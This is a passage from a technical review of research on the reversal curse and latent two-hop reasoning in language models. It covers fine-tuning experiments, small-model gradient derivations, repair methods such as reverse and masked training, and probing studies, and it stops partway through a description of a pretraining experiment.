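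If a model reads "A is B" in its prompt, it can usually answer questions that go from B to A. Berglund and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models three worked examples and each celebrity fact in one order, then asked for the fact in reverse. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, got at least 96 percent right, and the larger ones got everything right.

Some models struggle to reverse a fact. On a test about fathers and sons, *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts (2025)* finds that the older GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to a wrong name than to the right one, even when the fact is in its context. Mistral-7B, a larger model, nearly resolves the problem.

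Lampinen and colleagues compared stored and in-context facts more directly by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same training set in two ways, once through fine-tuning and once as text in the prompt. For the invented celebrities, they compared the probability of the right name with those of three wrong ones. The model was almost always right with the data in the prompt and almost never right after fine-tuning.

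The fine-tuned model almost never chose the right name, which is worse than the 25 percent expected from guessing. It kept choosing wrong names that had followed a description in training. Its score therefore reflects both a missing association and a strong tendency to choose those names, so it doesn't directly measure how much the model learned about the right name.

Lampinen and colleagues also found conditions under which the contrast shrinks. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did much worse at reversing facts given in its prompt. So a model may fail a reversal question because it handles unfamiliar words badly. Fine-tuning alone also produced some reversal when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers built a hierarchy of 110 categories with real-world structure but nonsense names. After training on statements such as "birds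 include eagles" (translated here into real names), the fine-tuned model chose "eagles are a type of bird" more often than chance.

They suggest that other facts may have helped. If the training text also says that eagles have wings, the model could connect eagles with birds without reversing anything. This would be a shortcut like those that complicate two-hop questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues used the same kind of hierarchy and reported accuracy near zero, but they used a different model and required it to produce the answer rather than score a few candidates.

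The models' success at reversing facts given in the prompt shows that they understand the question and the relation, at least for ordinary names. It is much weaker evidence about how they store facts, because attention can find both items in the prompt and use them in either order.

### When the model can see the possible answers

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the name-first and description-first celebrities, without the helper facts. They then asked the same questions in an open format, where the model had to produce the answer, and in a multiple-choice format with four options. The ranges below cover all six models. The open-question scores measure how many of the right words appeared in the answer.

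| Order in training | Question | Open | Four options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | Name given, description wanted | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description given, name wanted | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name given, description wanted | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description given, name wanted | 85–94% | 22–31% |

For name-first facts, the reversal curse almost disappears when the question is multiple choice. For description-first facts, the models could name Uriah Hawthorne when asked an open question about who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but they did no better than guessing when his name was one of four options.

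Lin and colleagues conclude from the name-first results that the models do learn that the name and description belong together, but have difficulty recalling facts backwards. Calderon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their tests on Wikipedia facts. When the answer options were shown, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of their 13 models, and nine did better on the reverse ones.

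But when the options are listed, a model that stored the fact in only one direction could answer correctly without reversing it. If "Daphne Barrington" is among them, the model can recall her description from her name, as it learned to do, and check whether it matches the one in the question.

This also accounts for the description-first results if the models start from names, and Lin and colleagues found evidence that they do. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models began with a name at least 70 percent of the time, whatever the question. For "Abyssal Melodies", one model wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. It had learned to recall Hawthorne from the description, but it started from a name and had no description to recall.

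Lin and colleagues note that a simpler mechanism, picking the name that appeared alongside the description in training, can't fully explain the models' results. It should work equally well for description-first facts.

Success on multiple-choice questions shows that the model has kept some association between name and description, even if it scores zero on open questions. But it doesn't show that the model can use the association in both directions, because that requires producing the missing item without seeing it.

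### Choices that a tester has to make

The relation must have a true inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse (2026)* points out that swapping the two items doesn't always produce one. "Eagles are birds" implies "birds include eagles", but not "birds are eagles", so a model that rejects the last sentence is correct. The reversed question should also have only one right answer. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies had 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, so many dates belonged to several people. They avoided this problem in questions that combined several attributes.

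Invented facts let testers control the order in which the model sees the two parts of a fact, but testers should check that no other training fact lets the model answer without reversing the tested fact, as a fact about wings might for eagles. Familiar-sounding names reduce the risk of mistaking trouble with nonsense words for trouble with reversal.

The test should first confirm that the model can answer a reworded question in the trained order. Otherwise, it may include facts the model never learned. Putting the fact in the prompt and asking the reversed question checks that the model understands the task. Training the model on other facts in both orders guards against attributing a failure to how it stores facts when it has only lacked practice with reversed questions.

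Keeping the name fixed and changing the description is a better way to measure small gains. The tester can compare the probability of "Daphne Barrington" after her own description with its probability after someone else's. Any general tendency to produce her name then affects both measurements equally. Berglund and colleagues made this comparison in a side experiment with one fact and found no difference. However, they used prompt tuning, which learns extra input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so their result is little evidence about facts stored in the weights.

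The tester also has to decide whether the model may write out intermediate steps. When Calderon and colleagues allowed this, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions fell from 9 points to 2. They think the extra steps mainly help the model find facts it has already stored. But a model can also use such steps to replace a reversal with several lookups in the trained order, and the test can then count the result as a reversal. Allen-Zhu and Li describe GPT-4 doing this to find the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote the verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number.

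## Why reversal fails, and whether the repairs produce a single stored fact

In a small enough model, the reversal curse occurs because training on "A is B" never changes the weights that the model uses to answer a question about B. Researchers have found several ways to repair the failure, but a repaired model could be using one stored fact in both directions or a separate fact for each. Only the first would be the shared storage that the compositional account describes.

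### One training step in a very small model

Suppose a language has four words, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and every text is two words long. "Alice Bob" means that Alice's husband is Bob. The model is a table of weights $W$, with a column for each word it can read and a row for each word it can predict. Let $e_A$ be the one-hot vector for Alice, which is a list with 1 in Alice's position and 0 everywhere else. After reading Alice, the model computes

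$$z = W e_A, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Multiplying by $e_A$ picks out Alice's column, so $z$ is the list of scores in that column. The second formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next word.

Training on "Alice Bob" reduces the loss $L = -\log p_B$, which is small when the model gives Bob a high probability. The gradient, which tells the algorithm how to change each weight, is

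$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p - e_B)\,e_A^{\top}$$

The gradient has the same shape as $W$. Because $e_A^{\top}$ is zero except in Alice's position, the gradient is zero outside Alice's column, so the training step changes only that column.

If all the weights start at zero, each word has a probability of 25 percent. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds 3/4 to Bob's score in Alice's column and subtracts 1/4 from the other three scores. This raises the probability of Bob after Alice to about 48 percent. To name Bob's wife, the model uses Bob's column, which is still all zeros, so the probability of Alice after Bob is still 25 percent. More training can bring the forward probability as close to 100 percent as desired, but the reverse probability stays at 25 percent. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* proves this for a vocabulary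 of any size.

Training on other couples doesn't help this model, because Bob's column changes only when Bob is the input word. Training on both "Carol Dave" and "Dave Carol" changes only the columns for Carol and Dave.

Real models don't use one-hot vectors, and their word vectors overlap. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a model in which each word has a fixed random vector and the score of word $y$ after word $x$ is $x^{\top}\Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is the table of weights. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for Alice and Bob, one training step on "Alice Bob" changes the score of Alice after Bob by

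$$\eta\,(a \cdot b)\,\bigl(a \cdot (b - \bar v)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar v$ is the average of all the word vectors, weighted by the model's predictions. The change is proportional to $a \cdot b$, the overlap between the two vectors. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles, so this overlap is small, typically about 0.04 for vectors of 768 numbers.

Zhu and colleagues trained their model on both directions of every pair except one, which they included only in the forward direction. They proved that, with long enough vectors, training can make the loss on the training data as small as desired while the loss on the missing reversal stays high. The result also holds when training starts from pretrained weights, if the new facts start at roughly chance probability. They proved a similar result for one-layer transformers under further assumptions, and their experiments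 with deeper transformers agreed with it.

Forcing a model's table of weights to be symmetric, so that the weight from Alice to Bob always equals the weight from Bob to Alice, would avoid the problem but cause others. Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss that treated both orders alike could teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall". A model therefore has to learn which relations can be reversed and how. Their two-word model has little means of learning such a rule, because its vectors are fixed and it has no separate words for relations.

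### Giving the model practice in the missing direction

The most direct repair is to train the model on text in which Bob comes before Alice. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this automatically in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* by training on every text twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. For example, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". The model still predicts from left to right, but now it must produce the name after the description.

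Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the invented celebrities from the original reversal test. One form of reverse training cut the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the chunks. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy in reverse from 0 to 99 percent for facts that put the name first, and from 4 to 70 percent for facts that put the description first. Another form kept only names intact and reversed everything else word by word. It scored 6 percent on description-first facts, because the model had practised writing the descriptions backwards.

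The same effect appears with names. On artificial facts about entities with five-word names, reversing the order of all the words in the training text gave 2 percent accuracy, while reversing the order but keeping each name intact gave 100 percent. So the model learns to produce the particular strings it was trained to produce, rather than a general skill of reading facts backwards.

On invented biographies, reverse training raised accuracy at giving a person's full name from 0 to 99 percent when the question listed all six attributes. Accuracy stayed at zero when the question gave only the birth date. Many people in the dataset share a birth date, but a model that had linked dates to names could still have been right about half the time. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model links the name to all the attributes jointly, because the name comes near the end of a reversed biography.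 If so, recall still depends on the form in which the fact appeared in training, even after the repair.

The gains were much smaller in pretraining, where the researchers could not target particular facts. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and ten tries, a model with 1.4 billion parameters named the celebrity 10.4 percent of the time after reverse training, compared with 3.9 percent after ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

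Masked training supplies the missing direction without rewriting the text. It hides some words in a sentence and trains the model to recover them from the words on both sides. If it hides "Alice" in "Alice's husband is Bob", the model has to predict Alice from Bob. BERT was trained this way. Masked diffusion models use the same kind of training, and they generate text by starting with a fully masked passage and filling it in over several steps.

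That still leaves something to explain, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out. In training, the gap comes before Bob, but in the question "Bob's wife is …" it comes after him. For a one-layer model, the researchers write Bob's contribution to the score for Alice as

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Here $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored weight from Bob to Alice, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how strongly the gap at position $i$ attends to Bob at position $j$. Many current models use word positions only to compute attention. In these models $Y_{A,B}$ is the same whichever side of the gap Bob is on, so a weight strengthened with Bob on one side is also available when Bob is on the other, as long as the gap still attends to Bob.

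An experiment supports this account. Researchers trained one-layer models on letter pairs in one order and tested them in the reverse order. A next-token model scored 0 percent. With ten-token sequences, a masked model scored 11.5 percent when position affected both the stored contribution and attention, 43.1 percent with a standard method in which position affects only attention, and 99.8 percent with another attention-only method in which distance just adds a constant to the attention score.

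Larger models show a similar contrast. After fine-tuning on the forward direction of one set of facts, the masked diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B were tested on the reverse direction. LLaDA scored 81.5 percent and Dream scored 35 percent, while three next-token models, including Qwen-3.5-4B, scored between 0 and 2.8 percent. Dream was built from a next-token model, which may be why it reverses less well than LLaDA.

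The weight that the analysis describes as shared, $Y_{A,B}$, is shared only between the two positions Bob can occupy. The forward question, which asks for Bob given Alice, uses a different weight, $Y_{B,A}$. In this one-layer account, masked training therefore works by learning two links from the same sentence.

### One entry or two in a repaired model

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a single, direction-free fact inside repaired models. They compared three kinds of training:

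- Ordinary next-token prediction.
- Masked training, as in BERT.
- Next-token prediction on examples that first show a masked copy of a fact and then the complete fact. The loss covers only the complete copy, so the model sometimes has to work out the masked part from the rest.

The table gives their accuracy on reversed questions. "Alice never hidden" means the researchers never masked the item that answers the reversed question.

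| Facts | Next-token | Masked | Masked copy, then full fact | Either repair, Alice never hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple artificial relations | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

On the last two sets, the masked model was BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the others were versions of Gemma-3 4B. The gap between the two repairs may therefore reflect differences between the models as well as differences in training.

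The last column shows that presenting both names together is not enough to teach the model to produce Alice's name from Bob's. In the masked-copy method, the model predicts Alice's name when it writes out the complete fact, even if her name was never hidden. But it can then take the name from the first copy without using Bob's.

In a related test, the researchers trained a masked model on forward facts in which the name Bob was never masked, then asked the ordinary forward question. The model scored 0 percent. It had seen Bob in every training example, but only as a clue, so it had never learned to produce the name.

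Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether masked training had merely taught the models that Alice and Bob go together. They gave the repaired models prompts that kept the original relation but put the second item first. For example, after training the models on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they asked what glon are more dangerous than. The models never answered "femp", so they had learned the direction of the relation.

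The researchers then compared feed-forward activations at the point where the model gives its answer. They reasoned that if both directions used one stored fact, the activations for a fact and its reversal would be closer together than those for unrelated facts. They measured the angle between activations for 20 facts, and a fact and its reversal stayed far apart under both repairs.

Two distant activations could still be related in a regular way, such as by a single shift that turns any fact's activation into that of its reversal. The researchers tested this by subtracting each reversed fact's activation from the forward fact's, then training a linear probe to tell these differences from those between a fact and some other fact. In the model trained with masked copies, the probe could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with other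 facts about the same subject.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the repaired models store the two directions as separate entries. The training experiments support this conclusion better than the activations do. When the model answers, it is about to produce Bob in one direction and Alice in the other, so its activations would differ even if both answers came from the same stored fact. The probe could detect only a linear pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that a more complicated mapping might connect the two directions. The measurements also disagree about which model groups facts by subject more strongly. Judged by distance, it is the model trained with masked copies, but the probe suggests it is the masked model.

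A more direct test would change the forward fact in a repaired model's weights and check whether the reverse answer changed too.

### The identity bridge

These repairs all train the model to get from Bob to Alice. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* instead adds training statements that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and relies on their effect on the weights.

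The proof uses a one-layer transformer that takes a person and a relation as input and adds their columns of weights. It assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband". The table of weights is the product of two smaller tables that are trained separately. Gradient descent on such a product tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm that still scores the right answer above any wrong one by a fixed margin on every training question. The nuclear norm measures a table's size, and minimising it favours tables with a simple structure.

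For two couples and forward facts only, the formulas in the proof give these weights, leaving out a constant factor:

| Score for | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dave | "husband" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Carol | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Bob | 7/12 | −5/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Dave | −5/12 | 7/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

For "Alice's husband", the model adds the columns for Alice and "husband". Bob scores 3/4 and everyone else scores −1/4, so he wins by 1. For "Bob's wife", it subtracts the "husband" column from Bob's column. Alice and Carol each score 1/6, and Bob and Dave each score −1/6, so the scores rule out the two husbands but don't distinguish between the wives. By the theorem, the right wife ties exactly with every other wife for any number of couples.

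To see what the identity statements change, consider only the weights that distinguish one couple from the other. They reduce to four numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{wife} \to \text{wife} & \text{husband} \to \text{wife} \\ \text{wife} \to \text{husband} & \text{husband} \to \text{husband} \end{pmatrix}$$

Call the number for husband to wife $g$. The forward facts require the number for wife to husband to be at least 1. With nothing else to learn, the two diagonal numbers are zero and the nuclear norm is $1 + |g|$, which is smallest when $g$ is zero. The identity statements require both diagonal numbers to be at least 1 as well. If all three are exactly 1, then for $g$ between 0 and 1 the nuclear norm is

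$$\sqrt{4 + (1-g)^2}$$

This shrinks as $g$ grows, so the simplest table that fits the training data now includes a link from each husband to his own wife. Other requirements on the weights keep $g$ below 1. For two couples, the full solution scores the correct wife about 0.44 higher than the other.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about "wife". If "wife" had its own vector, unconnected to "husband", training would never update its column, which would stay at zero. "Bob's wife" would then give the same scores as "Bob's name", so the model would answer "Bob". The researchers defend the assumption as an idealisation of what pretraining teaches, since relations in word vectors often correspond to directions. But the assumption builds in which relation is the inverse of which, and the theorem doesn't explain how a model could learn that.

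This difficulty arose when the researchers fine-tuned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 100 randomly matched pairs of names. With the plain statements "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", the model never learned to reverse the facts. Instead, it came to answer about 60 percent of the reversed questions by repeating the name in the question, such as answering "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob".

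The model reached about 50 percent only after the researchers reworded the training data. The new data stated that the name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times), that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is true of any married Alice, so it adds no information about whom she married. But it uses the inverse relation with Alice as the answer, and the training data included a sentence like this for every couple in the test. The model still has to carry this over from "Alice's husband" to "Bob", so it does generalise, but from training that includes the wife relation, not from the forward facts and bare identities alone.

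Accuracy also fell as the names got longer, from nearly 100 percent when each name was a one-token number to about 50 percent for two-token names and 10 percent for three-token names.

### Reversal as a binding problem

Wang and Sun conjecture that shorter names help because transformers are bad at binding in two ways. In cognitive science, the binding problem is the question of how a brain or network combines information from different places into one concept.

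One is the inconsistency already described, between reading a name and predicting it. The other is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another. A model builds its internal vector for an entity from a pattern of active neurons. If vectors $a$ and $b$ come from patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the same layer, a training step that involves both entities changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert \alpha \rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

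The first term is the change that would help the model with $a$. The second is a change meant for $b$, and its size depends on how much the two patterns overlap. Similar names activate similar neurons, so training the model on one person partly changes its representation of another person with a similar name. The formula covers only one layer and omits some of that layer's parts, but Wang and Sun expect the interference to build up over several layers.

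Their main evidence is the experiment in which standard transformers learned to reverse facts after they replaced each name with a single vector. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 across models with 1, 6, 12 or 18 layers and with between 2,500 and 100,000 entities in the facts that the models saw in both directions. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported each model's best score on the test questions at any point in training.

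These models weren't trained on the reversals they were tested on, so models can sometimes recall a fact in reverse after learning it through next-token prediction. The small-model derivation doesn't rule this out, because it keeps the word vectors fixed. GPT-2, whose design Wang and Sun followed, uses the same vector for a word as input and as output. Training the model to predict Bob after Alice therefore also changes the vector it uses when Bob is the input, which may let it use the forward fact to answer the reverse question.

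Wang and Sun needed a different design to get reversal when they restored the names. Their model predicts the internal vector of the next entity instead of its name, which pushes it to use the same representation for reading and predicting. This produced substantial reversal without training on the reversed facts. As the entanglement conjecture predicts, the design worked less well when more entities shared part of a name, or when more layers lay between the name and the entity's vector. However, they had to specify where in the network the entity's vector would be.

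The failure of the small next-token model that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained from scratch is hard to reconcile with this account. That model also had a single token for each entity, yet it failed at reversal despite practice on other facts, so single-token names are not enough on their own. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps, and their facts had a different structure, with only six pairs of relations. The training length or the structure of the facts might matter, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

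### A fact about storage or about the objective

Some researchers take the reversal curse as evidence of how models store facts. Others think it shows only the effect of the training objective. In the small model, both are right. Training on that objective doesn't change Bob's column, so the trained model has nothing about Alice there. The objective explains why a model stores a fact in one direction, but that explanation doesn't show that the model stores it in both.

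The next-token objective alone doesn't favour one direction. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025), a theoretical paper without experiments, argues that reversing an entire body of text letter by letter leaves the training problem essentially the same. A model trained on backwards English would learn to get from Bob to Alice but not from Alice to Bob. The direction of a stored fact comes from the order of the training text combined with an objective that predicts each word from only one side.

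The two readings disagree about what happens when training rewards connecting the two directions of a fact. If the objective were the only obstacle to a single stored fact, a better objective should produce one. Masked training seems to produce a second entry instead, although the evidence from activations is weak. However, the experiments with one vector per entity are evidence against any claim that transformers can store facts only one way. Those models gave correct answers to reversals that were not in their training data, as compositional storage predicts, although the answers don't show whether the models used one stored fact or two linked ones.

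A failed reversal is therefore good evidence that a particular model, trained in a particular way, cannot use a fact in both directions. It doesn't show that every transformer must have this limit, and a successful repair doesn't show that the model now stores a single fact. If the model stores a separate fact for each direction, changing Alice's husband from Bob to someone else in the forward direction will leave it still naming Alice as Bob's wife.

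## Testing whether a model can combine two facts without writing out steps

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, among those where it answers both single-fact questions correctly. For example, a model might know that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula, but fail to name Lula when asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The measure excludes questions where the model doesn't know one of the facts, because mistakes on those questions don't show whether it can combine facts.

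The size of the gap depends on whether the tester divides by all the questions or only by those for which the model has stored both facts. Suppose a model has stored both facts for 50 of 100 two-hop questions and misses 20 of those 50. The gap is 20 percent of all the questions, but 40 percent of the 50. The 40 percent figure is better for comparing models, because storing fewer facts doesn't by itself lower it.

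Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, larger models improved faster on single questions than on two-hop ones, so the gap between the two did not shrink with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms that later models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, still have this gap on a wider range of tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

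### Right answers that don't need both facts

The gap counts wrong answers, but a model may reach some right answers by a shortcut. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. But a model trained on many texts linking Johansson with the United States could give that answer without recalling 1984. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

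A description can also work as a name. Writers call Andrew Johnson the "17th US president" so often that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him. The model then needs only one lookup to answer a question about the 17th president's birthday.

For their 2025 shortcut-free test, Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models succeeded on over 80 percent of questions with a country as the bridge entity, but only about 6 percent of those with a year. If models could not combine stored facts, they should do badly on both.

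The country score may still be somewhat too high. A person's name, language and home town can all indicate a country, so a model might associate a person with a country's capital even if no training text mentions the two together. Balesni and colleagues interpret the test as evidence that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' success on real-world questions.

### Looking for each lookup separately

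In their earlier study, Yang and colleagues looked inside three LLaMA-2 models for signs of each lookup instead of scoring answers. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types.

To test for the first lookup, researchers changed the song title in a prompt and used the logit lens to check whether the new singer's name became more probable at the end of the title. For example, in a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Thriller", they replaced "Thriller" with "Superstition" and checked the probability of "Stevie". At the best layer, the name became more probable in 71 percent of cases in the model with 7 billion parameters and 78 percent in the one with 70 billion, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

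To test the second lookup, they nudged the same activation in the direction that makes "Stevie" more probable. If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, its predictions should move closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in 64 percent of cases in the smallest model and 61 percent in the largest, again compared with 50 percent by chance. Larger models were therefore better at identifying the singer, but no better at using his identity to find his mother.

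Both signs appeared together in up to 46 percent of cases in the smallest model, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Results varied widely by question type. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model showed both signs in more than 64 percent of prompts. The paper's abstract gives this figure as more than 80 percent, but the threshold in the analysis is 64 percent, the rate expected if two independent lookups each worked 80 percent of the time.

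These results are weaker evidence than correct answers to questions that can't be answered by a shortcut. The second test records only whether the predictions moved in the right direction, not how far, so the effect on the answer could be tiny. A model might also identify Stevie Wonder and still produce "Lula" because it had read her name near the song's title. On the other hand, the researchers tracked one layer at a time and may have missed lookups spread across several.

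### Scores for newer models

Tests from 2024 suggested that models rarely combine two facts without writing out the steps. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested nine models from the Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT families on real-world questions, counting only questions where the model knew both facts. Without chain of thought, Llama 3.1 405B got every question wrong in about half of the categories.

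More recent models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts mention Tesla and radon together, and the answers vary enough that always giving the most common one scores below 5 percent. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 9.7 percent for GPT-4, from 2023. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34 percent on three-hop questions, and no model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

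The scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. Without filler, Gemini scored 46 percent on two-hop questions and Opus 17 percent. Filler contains no intermediate answer, so answering correctly with it still counts as latent composition. It gives the network more tokens at which to compute, but it does not feed Tesla's age into the first layer, as a written "86" would.

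These figures have several weaknesses:

- Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the score at a bit less than 10 percent.
- He chose facts that seemed unrelated but did not search any training data. Some questions are open to shortcuts. One asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union, and an encyclopedia article on West Virginia probably gives both the number and the motto.
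- He checked single facts only for Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7 percent of them. GPT-4's low score may partly reflect facts it didn't know.
- Scores depend on which facts the questions use. With better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53.

Greenblatt also compared questions that require recalling two separate facts with questions that require using one result to look up another fact. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 percent on sums such as "the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died", but only 7.3 percent when it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89 to 36 percent. The two sets did not use exactly the same facts, but a difference this large suggests that the models can recall two facts at once and struggle to use a computed result as the input to another lookup. One would expect this difficulty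 if a model represents an answer it has computed differently from a word it has read.

The same kind of chain was easy when the facts were in the prompt. Opus 4.5 got all the two-hop and three-hop questions right when the prompt included tables listing every possible answer to each step and repeated both the question and the tables.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues ran the Russ and Hay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained the models on two-hop questions about 450 of the 693 invented triplets, and on only the single facts for the other 243. On two-hop questions about those 243, all four models did well with chain of thought and scored at chance without it.

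As with the reversal curse, accuracy alone could hide a small gain, so the researchers also examined the probabilities that Llama and Qwen assigned to answers. Throughout training, the models gave the right city about the same probability as a random city from the other test answers. They had therefore learned nothing measurable about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, although they had been trained on the same kind of question about 450 other couples.

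One possible cause is that the network looks up the spouse too late to use the layers that hold the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the failure. If training scattered facts evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be near 50 percent.

They then tried to make Llama store the facts in the order it would need them. They trained the spouse facts into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplace facts into layers 12 to 24, freezing the other layers each time, and then trained all layers on the two-hop questions for the 450 practice triplets. They ran this sequence twice. The probability of the right answers rose slightly but remained close to chance.

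This makes layer order an unlikely explanation on its own, but the intervention was imperfect. Training in stages also made the model worse at single-fact questions and at chain of thought, and the stage that updated every layer could have changed where the facts were stored. The second lookup could also fail with the facts in the right order. The birthplace layers learned to respond to "Hay" as a word in the text, so the lookup will fail if the spouse lookup produces a vector too different from the one for the written word.

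The researchers also tried to help Llama find the bridge entity. While training it on the two-hop questions, they added a reward at layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes the spouse. One version rewarded the model when the logit lens could read "Hay" from the activation there, and the other when the activation resembled Hay's input vector. Neither version improved the answers.

The model learned to produce the right spouse at layer 10 for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment can't show whether it would have found the birthplace given the right spouse. Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward encouraged the model to identify the spouse but not to use that result in a second lookup.

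### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama could answer some two-hop questions without writing out steps when each training document contained both facts, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." It also succeeded when both facts were in its prompt instead of its training data, shuffled together with the facts from ten other triplets.

Success when both facts appear in the same training document is poor evidence of composition. "Russ" comes before "Showing" in that document, so a model learning to predict "Showing" can link it directly to Russ and ignore Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation, and such a link is a shortcut by the usual definition. Success when the facts are in the prompt does require combining them, but not retrieving them from the model's weights.

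### One invented fact and one real fact

The strongest positive evidence comes from an experiment that Balesni and colleagues added in a later version of the paper. They trained Llama only on facts about invented people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked it about real properties of her favorite language, such as its release year or its creator, Martin Odersky. Since Nadia doesn't exist, no pretraining document could mention her and Odersky together.

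The researchers repeated this with 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question. Llama could recall over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. Its training on the invented facts included no two-hop questions, and without chain of thought it answered about 20 percent of them correctly. Assuming it was right only when it could recall the real fact, it combined the two facts in about 30 percent of those cases.

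This changed the paper's conclusion. The first version, from November 2024, called models' complete failure to combine separately learned facts the "two-hop curse" and concluded that models lack a general ability to combine such facts. It suggested that successes on real-world questions came from documents that mention both facts, but that can't explain the Nadia and Odersky result. The later version, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, withdraws the general claim and states that models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. It still reports that models fail to combine wholly invented facts.

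The researchers don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. In preliminary experiments, the number of wordings, learning rate and training length did not explain it.

### One hundred thousand invented people

Pretraining might provide something that fine-tuning doesn't, and testing this requires controlling everything a model reads. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as birthday and university, plus a friend and an enemy. For example, a two-hop question asks when Zinedine's closest friend was born without naming the friend, Thierry.

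The researchers divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group, with each person in the same group as their friends and enemies. They trained the models on single facts about everyone and, for the exposed group only, on combined sentences that link a person to an attribute of their friend or enemy. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about 75 percent of the exposed group and tested them on the rest of that group and on the held-out group.

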